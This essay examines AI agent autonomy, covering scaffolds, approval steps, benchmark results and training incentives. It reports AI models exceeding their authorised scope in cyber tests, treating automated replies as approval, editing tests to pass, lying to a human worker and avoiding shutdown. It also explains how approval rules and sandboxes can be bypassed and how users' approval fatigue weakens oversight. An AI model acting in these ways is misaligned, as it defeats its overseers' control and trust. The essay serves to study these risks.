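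This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which is mostly a matter of ability. An incompetent agent that deletes files without asking and passes only when a person does half the work would be assigned a low level, even though it acts without permission all the time. A certificate meant to cap an agent's independence needs a different test, one that counts the actions the agent takes without the consent its level requires.

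Even that count would leave doubt about rare lapses. If an agent oversteps its level on a fraction *v* of tasks, the probability that it never does so in *n* tests is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. With *v* at 1% and 300 tests, this is about 5%. An examiner who sees 300 clean results can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but at 1%, an agent would overstep about 100 times in a day of 10,000 tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the agent behaves the same way in both.

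Examiners can learn some things with more certainty by reading the scaffold. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its code, without running it. There are five scores, each low, middle or high. Two concern impact, and cover what actions the agent can take and whether it works in a restricted environment or can reach both the internet and the machine it runs on. The other three concern oversight, and cover whether the interactions between agents have a fixed limit, how often the agents consult a person, and what records people can see.

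They tried this on AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. Its `human_input_mode` setting determines whether an agent waits for a person after every step, only when deciding whether to end, or never. A developer can switch between these by changing one word, without changing the model's weights. This is more direct evidence that permission is separate from ability than the five sketches are.

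Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen. Eight received the highest score for actions because they could run any code. Seven received the highest score for human involvement because their agents never consulted the user. All ten kept logs or gave users some other view of what the agents did.

The raters agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For actions, kappa was only 0.30. Cihon and colleagues point out that developers can add their own tools or use a second framework, which makes the possible actions hard to list. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all cases belong in one category, as they did here, so 0.30 may understate how often the raters agreed.

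A high score for human involvement can also be hard to interpret, because one agent may talk to the user while directing several others that never do. Code inspection cannot reveal behaviour that appears only when the agent runs, or how its users respond. It works best for fixed limits, such as a cap on the number of rounds. Certifiers would still have to run the agent to check anything that depends on the model's judgement.

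### Control without approving every action

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who describe AI as normal technology, also think people can choose how much control to keep, but they have little faith in approval steps. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the person ends up approving actions without real review, or the company loses business to a less safe competitor. In arguing this, they concede much of the economic case for agents. Feng and colleagues also worry about rubber-stamping, and observe that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none.

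Narayanan and Kapoor look instead to methods from engineering and computer security. Some of them would apply to the research agent like this:

- **Auditing.** Before release and at intervals afterwards, the company checks how well the agent's reports meet their stated purpose.
- **Monitoring.** Software watches the agent as it works and calls a person when something unusual happens, such as an attempt to open the payroll files.
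- **Least privilege.** The agent gets only the access the job requires, perhaps permission to read public websites and write to one folder.
- **Fail-safes.** If the agent malfunctions or exceeds a limit, such as 1,000 downloads in an hour, the system stops it and returns to a safe state.

They also recommend making actions reversible, for example by keeping old versions of every file. None of these methods requires the user to approve anything, so a company could apply them all to a level 5 agent. Feng and colleagues' scale measures only the user's involvement, so the organisation that runs an agent at the top level may still control it closely.

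Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls largely because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They want regulation to cover cases where that commercial incentive fails, including when competition rewards carelessness.

They are less worried about tendencies. Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether it is zero. Their example is a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone gave it important decisions. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can test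 for.

Early trials catch faults that appear in ordinary work. They are less likely to catch a tendency that appears only when a task is unusually hard or an agent has unusually wide access, because early trials avoid those conditions. Least privilege is the better protection against such tendencies, since it limits the damage whatever the agent tends to do, as long as the limits hold. It also makes the agent less useful, since an agent that can read only public websites cannot analyse a company's own sales.

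The two continued to develop this position in 2026. In February the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, reported that they had helped write a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. If an agent gets 90% of its tasks right, a company can send the rest to a person when they are always the same kind of task, but someone has to check everything when the failures are unpredictable. In June their newsletter, which shares its title with the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, still described AI as "transformative but normal technology". Both statements came before the July attack on Hugging Face.

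### The case for ruling out full autonomy

If people choose an agent's level of autonomy, they can also decide that some levels should not exist. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for this. All four worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. Their scale has five steps, based on how much of a program's course the model determines:

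1. The program merely displays the model's output.
2. The output determines which of two paths the program takes.
3. The model selects a function and the inputs to it.
4. The model also determines which step comes next and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and the program runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and research, and considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grow with autonomy because the agent can do more work with less guidance, but the risks to privacy, safety and security grow too. At the first four levels, developers write the functions and can, for example, block messages to outsiders, while at the fifth the model can produce a function that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet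 missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and recommend semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion depends heavily on what counts as full autonomy. The research agent in Feng and colleagues' example can run code at every level, so it would be at Mitchell and colleagues' fifth step even when a collaborator can take over at any moment. So would eight of the ten AutoGen applications. If everything at that step counts as fully autonomous, Mitchell and colleagues would have developers stop building ordinary programming agents. Elsewhere they define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent that runs its programs in a sealed part of the computer. The narrower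 definition is more sensible, but it doesn't specify how tight the constraints have to be, which a regulator would need to know.

| Source | What the scale grades | What the top level means |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The role left to the user | The user can only read a log or switch the agent off |
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much of the program's course the model determines | The model writes new code and the program runs it |
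| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The capacity to act without outside direction | The system performs all tasks without oversight or control |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | What an organisation authorises | People set policies and the agents make the decisions |

A law against "fully autonomous agents" would therefore cover different products depending on whose scale its drafters used. The researchers agree more about when full autonomy is acceptable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider it undesirable unless the system's effects are contained, its aims are robustly aligned with people's and its capabilities are significantly limited. Feng and colleagues make a similar exception for sealed environments. Mitchell and colleagues allow no such exception, but the 1980 false alarm does little to justify their stricter rule, because the effects of a mistaken nuclear launch would not have been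 contained and so would fall outside the exceptions anyway.

### Whether the setting holds

A level of autonomy is only as firm as the mechanism that enforces it. In a simple scaffold that mechanism is the approval step, and a programmer could write it in at least two ways:

```
A   needs_approval = request.tool in ["log_in", "send_email", "delete_file"]

B   answer = run_model(weights, "Is this action consequential? " + request)
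    needs_approval = (answer == "yes")
```

Version A is a fixed rule, and nothing the model outputs can change the list. But the research agent also has a tool for running programs, and a one-line program can delete a file. Because the request would name `run_code`, which is not on the list, the agent could delete the file without anyone's approval. This could happen without any attempt to evade the rule, for example while the agent is clearing space for a dataset. The developer could require approval for every program, which would bring back the burden of constant checking, or run the programs in a container, a closed-off part of the computer from which they cannot reach the user's files.

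Version B could catch the deletion by either route, but only if the model's answer is right. The safeguard therefore depends on what the model learned in training, including any tendency to treat its own actions as harmless. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, listing as open questions how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential and how to stop a misaligned agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note safety researchers' concern that highly capable agents could escape the environments meant to confine them. In that case, version A with a container would fail too.

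So permission is independent of ability and tendency when something outside the model enforces it and the model cannot bypass it. Levels 2 to 4 rarely meet that condition completely, because part of their appeal is that the agent decides when to involve the user. They also depend on users doing what their role requires. Lassiter and Bent describe a study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

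The evidence is mixed on whether developers will choose low levels of autonomy. ExxonMobil kept two systems one level below what they could do, while seven of the ten AutoGen applications never consulted the user. One possible reason is that ExxonMobil would have to pay for a damaged well, whereas the author of a free programming tool loses little when it deletes a stranger's files. Ten applications are too few to settle this, and several are platforms on which other people build agents. ExxonMobil's restraint may also be temporary, since the company designed its advisory system so that parts could move up a level as automatic checks improve.

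Default settings give regulators one way to influence the choice. Cihon and colleagues report that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, so a cautious default in one framework could affect many products. But defaults may have limited effect. AutoGen runs code in a container unless a developer changes the setting, yet Cihon and colleagues gave seven of the ten applications the highest score for environment, which means the agents could reach both the internet and the machine they ran on.

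## The same model in different scaffolds

A scaffold sets what an agent may do, at least while its limits hold. Step 3 of the sceptic's argument, that people supply the autonomy, would be much stronger if the scaffold also supplied the agent's ability and tendencies. Researchers can check whether it does by running one model in several scaffolds and several models in one scaffold. If agency came only from the scaffold, the results would change with the scaffold but not with the model.

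### One model with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation uses to test AI agents. The games are two-dimensional and turn-based, and they come without instructions. An agent receives a text version of each frame and has to discover by experiment what its moves do and how to win. People can solve all the games, and an agent scores well if it needs few moves compared with people.

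In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in two scaffolds. The "standard harness" is deliberately minimal and the same for every company's models. The "Provider Adapter" uses memory features designed by the model's developer. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort sets how much private working the model produces before it acts.

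| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows most clearly what the memory features add, though it concerns an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models write out private reasoning before each action, and the official scaffold deleted this reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's own scaffold kept the reasoning, and when the record grew too long, it replaced the older part with a summary, a method called compaction. The Provider Adapter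 also kept Astra's reasoning and used compaction.

Suppose by move 30 the model has worked out that a switch opens a door only when a block is on the left. If the scaffold keeps the reasoning, the model can start move 31 from that rule. If it doesn't, the model has to infer the rule again from the previous 30 moves, unless it wrote the rule in its notes. Astra's notes in the standard harness were unusually good, with a code-like shorthand for objects and planned moves, but they did not fully replace the lost reasoning.

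The scaffold clearly affects a model's score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The adapter preserved the model's earlier reasoning but contained no plan for any game. OpenAI trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness withholds something they learned to use. OpenAI has an interest in scaffolds that raise its scores, but this explanation fits the results. ARC Prize continues to report the standard score to compare every company's models under the same conditions.

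Those conditions also isolate the effect of changing the model. In the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. TNW notes that many people, including its own reporters, had instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combines the effects of a new model and a new scaffold.

Better memory raised Sol's score but did not bring it level with Astra, the stronger model. On ARC Prize's public games, OpenAI's scaffold raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored 62.7% without the scaffold's memory features, on a different, partly private set of games. Sol had scored lower on that set than on the public one, so the difference in games probably doesn't explain Astra's lead.

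ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs in a sealed environment. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs for finding routes, for combat and for the guards' patrols, and used another to check its predictions against the game. People supplied the sealed environment, but the model wrote much of the software it then used. The boundary between model and scaffold is therefore less clear in practice than in the ten-line loop.

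### Plain loops and commercial products

In February, METR (2026) found much smaller differences when it compared two of its own scaffolds with two commercial coding products. METR's ReAct scaffold is close to the ten-line loop, in which the agent acts, sees the result and repeats. Before every action, its Triframe scaffold calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then carries out the highest-rated action.

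The commercial products were OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex is also a fairly simple loop, with a better tool for editing files, while Claude Code can start helper agents to search code or make plans. Both come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and each company had optimised its product for its own models.

METR recalculated its results from random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what we would expect if the two scaffolds were equally good. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5% of them, which suggests Triframe may be better, but the difference is not statistically significant.

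The comparison may be slightly unfair to the commercial products, which are designed for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR also thought small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might have moderately improved the results. Computing budgets probably don't explain the results, because giving Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed its result.

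One likely reason for the contrast with ARC-AGI-3 is that METR adjusts its setup on practice tasks to remove avoidable failures, whereas ARC Prize deliberately keeps its standard harness minimal. A model can perform much worse when its scaffold leaves out something basic, such as the model's own earlier reasoning. Once the scaffold provides these basics, more elaborate software may add little.

This is a problem for anyone who certifies agents. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns of a "capability overhang", in which a poor scaffold hides much of a model's ability until a small repair releases it. An examiner who tested Sol only in the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold would have missed most of what it could do in those games. A customer could then have recovered that ability by changing two settings, without access to the weights.

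### Better weights in a simple loop

AutoGPT, a March 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, shows the limits of a scaffold around a weak model. It had most of the parts people now associate with agents. It prompted the model to write a plan, criticise it and choose a command. The program could search the web, save files and store information for later. By default, the user had to approve each command, but a "continuous mode" removed that step.

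AutoGPT attracted a lot of attention, but users soon found that it repeated searches, lost track of what it had done and rarely finished long jobs. The program could keep running the model, but that did not make the next output any better. Continuous mode let it act without the user's approval at each step, even though it had very little ability.

ReAct is a plainer loop than AutoGPT's, yet newer models in it can complete tasks that take a skilled person hours. METR measures this with the *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent is expected to complete half the time. Task length here means how long a human expert needs. METR gives each agent a large set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

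P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* were 60 minutes and *k* were 1, the agent would be expected to succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR estimates that GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it added in May 2026, is at least 16 hours, or at least 240 times as long. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. METR used more than one scaffold, so this comparison is less clean than the ARC-AGI-3 scores. But METR found no significant gain from the commercial scaffolds it tried, so scaffolds are unlikely to account for much of a 240-fold increase.

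METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizons measure task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster than people. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had. Uncertainty is large even below that limit. In a January post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

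Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. METR's tasks are also neater than most jobs, because a computer has to score the results. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap is growing.

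METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But models did badly when the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

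The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested long unsupervised work more directly by giving agents an objective inside a simulated company network and no further guidance. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and its successor in all 12, while Sol never did. Astra's median successful run lasted 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the agents more access than AISI intended. AISI also said that a better scaffold could improve the results, so Sol's failures don't prove it can't succeed.

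Most of the difference in ability between an agent from 2023 and one from 2026 comes from the model's weights, so the strong form of the sceptic's claim is wrong about ability. A poor scaffold can still hide much of what a model can do.

### How training makes a model persistent

Pre-training already gives a model a great deal of knowledge about plans, because people's books, code and instructions record how they solved problems. Reinforcement learning on long tasks makes it more likely to use this knowledge and carry on after a setback. In a simplified form, the process works like this:

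1. The developer puts the model in a scaffold and sets a task that a computer can check, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests.
2. The model makes many attempts. They differ because the program that runs the model picks fragments of text partly at random.
3. A checking program gives each attempt a reward, say 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
4. An algorithm compares each reward with the average. It adjusts the weights to make the outputs in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.
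5. The developer repeats this with many other tasks.

In symbols, the adjustment to the weights is proportional to

Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) ∇ log p(attempt *i*)

where Rᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, R̄ is the average reward, and ∇ log p is the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more likely.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts. In six of them it runs the tests, finds an error and tries another repair, and three of the six succeed. In the other ten it submits its first repair without checking, and one succeeds. The average reward is 4/16, or 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The six attempts with checking total +1.5, and the ten without it total −1.5. Training therefore makes checking more likely, although nobody wrote an instruction to check.

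In the ten-line loop, a model that submits its first repair makes no further tool request, so the run ends with most of its 100 rounds unused. After training, the model makes another request, so the same loop runs longer. Although the scaffold sets the limit, the weights largely determine how many rounds the agent uses.

Recovering from errors is especially useful on long tasks. If a task has 200 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the model notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and its chance of success rises to about 82%. Training that rewards only the final result will therefore favour models that recover from errors.

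Training can also favour cheating. A model that edits the tests to make them pass gets the same reward as one that repairs the program, unless the checker detects the edit. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites Anthropic's account that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the answers a test expected instead of solving the general problem, and sometimes changed the tests. Anthropic did not want this behaviour, and no customer asked for it.

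The evidence that this kind of training caused the recent gains is good but mostly indirect. Models have improved most in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and less where success is hard to define. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons have grown about tenfold a year recently, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. But developers also changed their models' size and training data, and they publish too little for outsiders to separate these causes.

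### Different models in the same test

If training also produces tendencies, models with different weights should behave differently under the same conditions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports results from a simulated AISI test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed attacks outside the authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

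A difference in scaffold is unlikely to explain results from the same test, but a difference in ability may partly explain them. The rate of completed unauthorised attacks depends on both a model's tendency to attempt them and its skill in carrying them out. AISI did report that Astra carried out unauthorised attack activity at a higher rate, including activity that stopped short of a complete attack. Its main caveat was that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation.

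Other tests rank the models differently. OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The Decoder reports that AISI's tests for cheating found smaller differences, with five models breaking the rules of cybersecurity exercises in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate and GPT-5.4 the highest, so cheating did not simply rise with ability. In another exercise, AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models and recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, though all 19 came from only 10 runs.

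These results suggest that a model's tendencies depend on both its weights and its situation. No single score can describe how readily a model oversteps its instructions, because a different test may reverse the ranking of models. But a company that replaces one model with another in the same scaffold may get an agent that oversteps more often, so people supply the tendency mainly by training the model.

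### Whether persistence amounts to wanting

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that ability and tendency are much harder to separate than this. He argues that an AI system able to complete long tasks will necessarily behave as if it wants things. In his sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program wants checkmate because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does.

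His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Long tasks in the real world involve obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system succeeds at them only if it keeps finding new ways towards the same target.
3. The target it learns need not be the one its developers intended.
4. A person who tries to stop the system is one more obstacle.

For step 3, Soares compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who had more surviving descendants, but it gave them desires for food, company and admiration, and people later invented birth control. Similarly, a model rewarded for passing tests may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with passing them.

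Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, partly because Soares's definition of wanting is close to a description of success at long tasks. He himself calls the connection almost a tautology. Step 3 is a real possibility, as the agent that ignored the moved coin showed, but it does not follow from the first two.

Step 4 needs more support than he gives it. A chess program overcomes every defence on the board but does nothing to stop its owner from closing the window, because the window is not part of the game. An agent with access to a whole computer may be able to affect its own off-switch, but whether it does so depends on what its training rewarded. Developers can also reward agents for stopping when told to, and an agent can be persistent in repairing a program yet reliably leave it alone when instructed. But training for long tasks rewards getting past obstacles in general, so developers have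 to teach the exceptions well enough to hold in situations they did not foresee.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and ten colleagues at AISI dispute much of the evidence offered for such tendencies. They argue that researchers have read too much into weak experiments. They do not address Soares's argument directly, and they accept that AI systems could in theory scheme, meaning pursue unwanted goals covertly and strategically.

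Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Trainers reported impressive sentences, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research has similar problems because it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses words such as "pretending" that presuppose the answer.

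*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for a book by Soares and Yudkowsky, credits an OpenAI model with the idea of getting a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. Summerfield and colleagues, who discuss the same example, point out that a researcher suggested hiring someone on the website TaskRabbit, and that the researcher also did the browsing because the model could not. The model did produce a lie about having poor eyesight, but the case is much weaker evidence of initiative than the website implies.

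Their point about control conditions applies to many tests of whether models resist shutdown. Researchers may tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to allow a shutdown, and then report that it sometimes avoids the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless equivalent, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and it then learns that another is better. If it wavers between the two, that shows how it handles conflicting instructions, and nobody would call it a threat. This also matters for the sceptic's step 1, because a model produces nothing without an input, so researchers always have to work out how much of its behaviour came from the input they chose.

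AISI's 2026 test meets some of these objections because it counted outcomes over many runs and compared three models in the same setting, rather than relying on one striking transcript. The setting was still artificial, though the July attack on Hugging Face shows that unauthorised action also happens outside simulations. Neither the test nor the attack establishes that a model wants anything beyond its task. A regulator can act on a measured rate of unauthorised action without settling that question, but the answer affects what to expect from more capable models. If Soares is right, the rate will tend to rise with ability unless developers find a way to control what models learn to pursue. The results so far are mixed and do not show a steady rise.

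### Permission and the missing person

Permission is different, because people can change it completely without changing the weights. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could only choose moves in a game and write notes. In PRO-LONG it could also run programs in a sealed environment, and in AISI's test it could reach a simulated internet. The sceptic's step 3 is right about all three settings, since the people who built them chose what the model could affect.

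Help Net Security reports that in AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written it. The two older models never asked for permission. The scaffold could have stopped Astra when it asked, but an approval step is useful only if it blocks the action until a person answers.

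Written instructions did not provide the same protection. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks outside that scope. A written instruction, like an approval step that relies on the model's own judgement, works only if the model follows it, whereas a missing network connection restricts every model in the same way. AISI recommends considering sealed environments and monitoring as further protection, but warns that both may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

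## How Claude Code users came to approve fewer actions

An approval step protects people only if someone reads the request, which takes time. Step B of the case that autonomy will come regardless is that useful agents create pressure to grant autonomy. If this is right, people who use agents every day should gradually stop approving actions one by one. The best public data on this are about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user before each of these actions unless the user had changed the settings.

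### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sources of data. The first is Claude Code's records, which let Anthropic follow whole sessions, including what users approved and when they interrupted. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool requests from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. The API covers many more kinds of agent, but Anthropic could not link the requests into sessions, so it had to analyse each one separately.

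Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Most people still gave the agent quick jobs, but a few left it alone for much longer than before.

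Experienced users also approved fewer actions themselves. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude Code, but have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

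The API data showed a similar pattern. People had some involvement in 87% of tool requests on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds because its method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The comparison between new and experienced users covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. If so, the comparison overstates how much individual users changed.

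The data are also limited because they come from one company and mostly concern software, where people can test the results. Claude itself classified how complex the tasks were and whether a person was involved, and Anthropic's staff couldn't check these classifications because privacy rules kept them from reading the conversations.

### Why a smooth rise matters

The longest turns lengthened steadily across model releases. If their length depended only on the model's ability, it should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic infers that other causes contributed, such as users learning to trust the agent and attempting harder tasks, and improvements to the product. It describes a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points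 out that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make a similar argument. All three companies benefit if customers believe this argument.

The inference is reasonable, but ability may still have played a large part. People need time to find out what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement can lead to a gradual change in use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at one software company adopted each new model over several months. Anthropic's own staff also interrupted or corrected Claude Code less as it improved, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

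The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If so, the same models ran for less time because their users and tasks had changed.

Anthropic's explanation is that the model, the user and the product "co-construct" autonomy. The product sets the default, and the user can change it or interrupt the model. The model can stop to ask questions, which Claude Code did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to do this, so a tendency in the model's weights can also reduce its autonomy.

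A follow-up in June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Messages from people who knew the subject well set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Some users may therefore give the agent more freedom because they can tell it more precisely what they want.

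### The cost of approving every action

In the earlier example, checking one agent's 200 hourly requests at 15 seconds each took 50 minutes. More generally,

checking time per hour = *n* × *r* × *s*

where *n* is the number of agents, *r* is the number of requests each one makes per hour, and *s* is the time spent on each request. Five agents working in parallel would make 1,000 requests and need 250 minutes of checking for every hour they ran. One person trying to keep up would have 3.6 seconds per request and no time for anything else. Some people do work this way. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's usage data, 28.6% of the company's employees ran five or more agents at once in a given week.

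The easiest term to reduce is *s*, because users can click without reading. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably for harmless commands.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were in an ordinary coding study. It replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own files would probably refuse more often. But the low stakes don't explain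 why testers refused less often after handling more requests.

Independent research also suggests that people stop reading what they approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and about a third of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. In February, Anthropic attributed the rise in automatic approval to growing trust, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may instead reflect fatigue or a deadline.

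*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The types included reading secret files and running destructive commands. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% did this, compared with 43% of those who did not, so warning people about the danger may not help much. Neither survey used a random sample, and both relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour.

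Wu and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the idea that people watch the agent instead of approving its actions. More than half of the developers said they watched and intervened when needed. But those who gave agents more autonomy did not report using more safeguards, and only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Developers intervened more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Watching works well for correcting a misunderstanding but poorly for stopping a command that deletes a folder in under a second.

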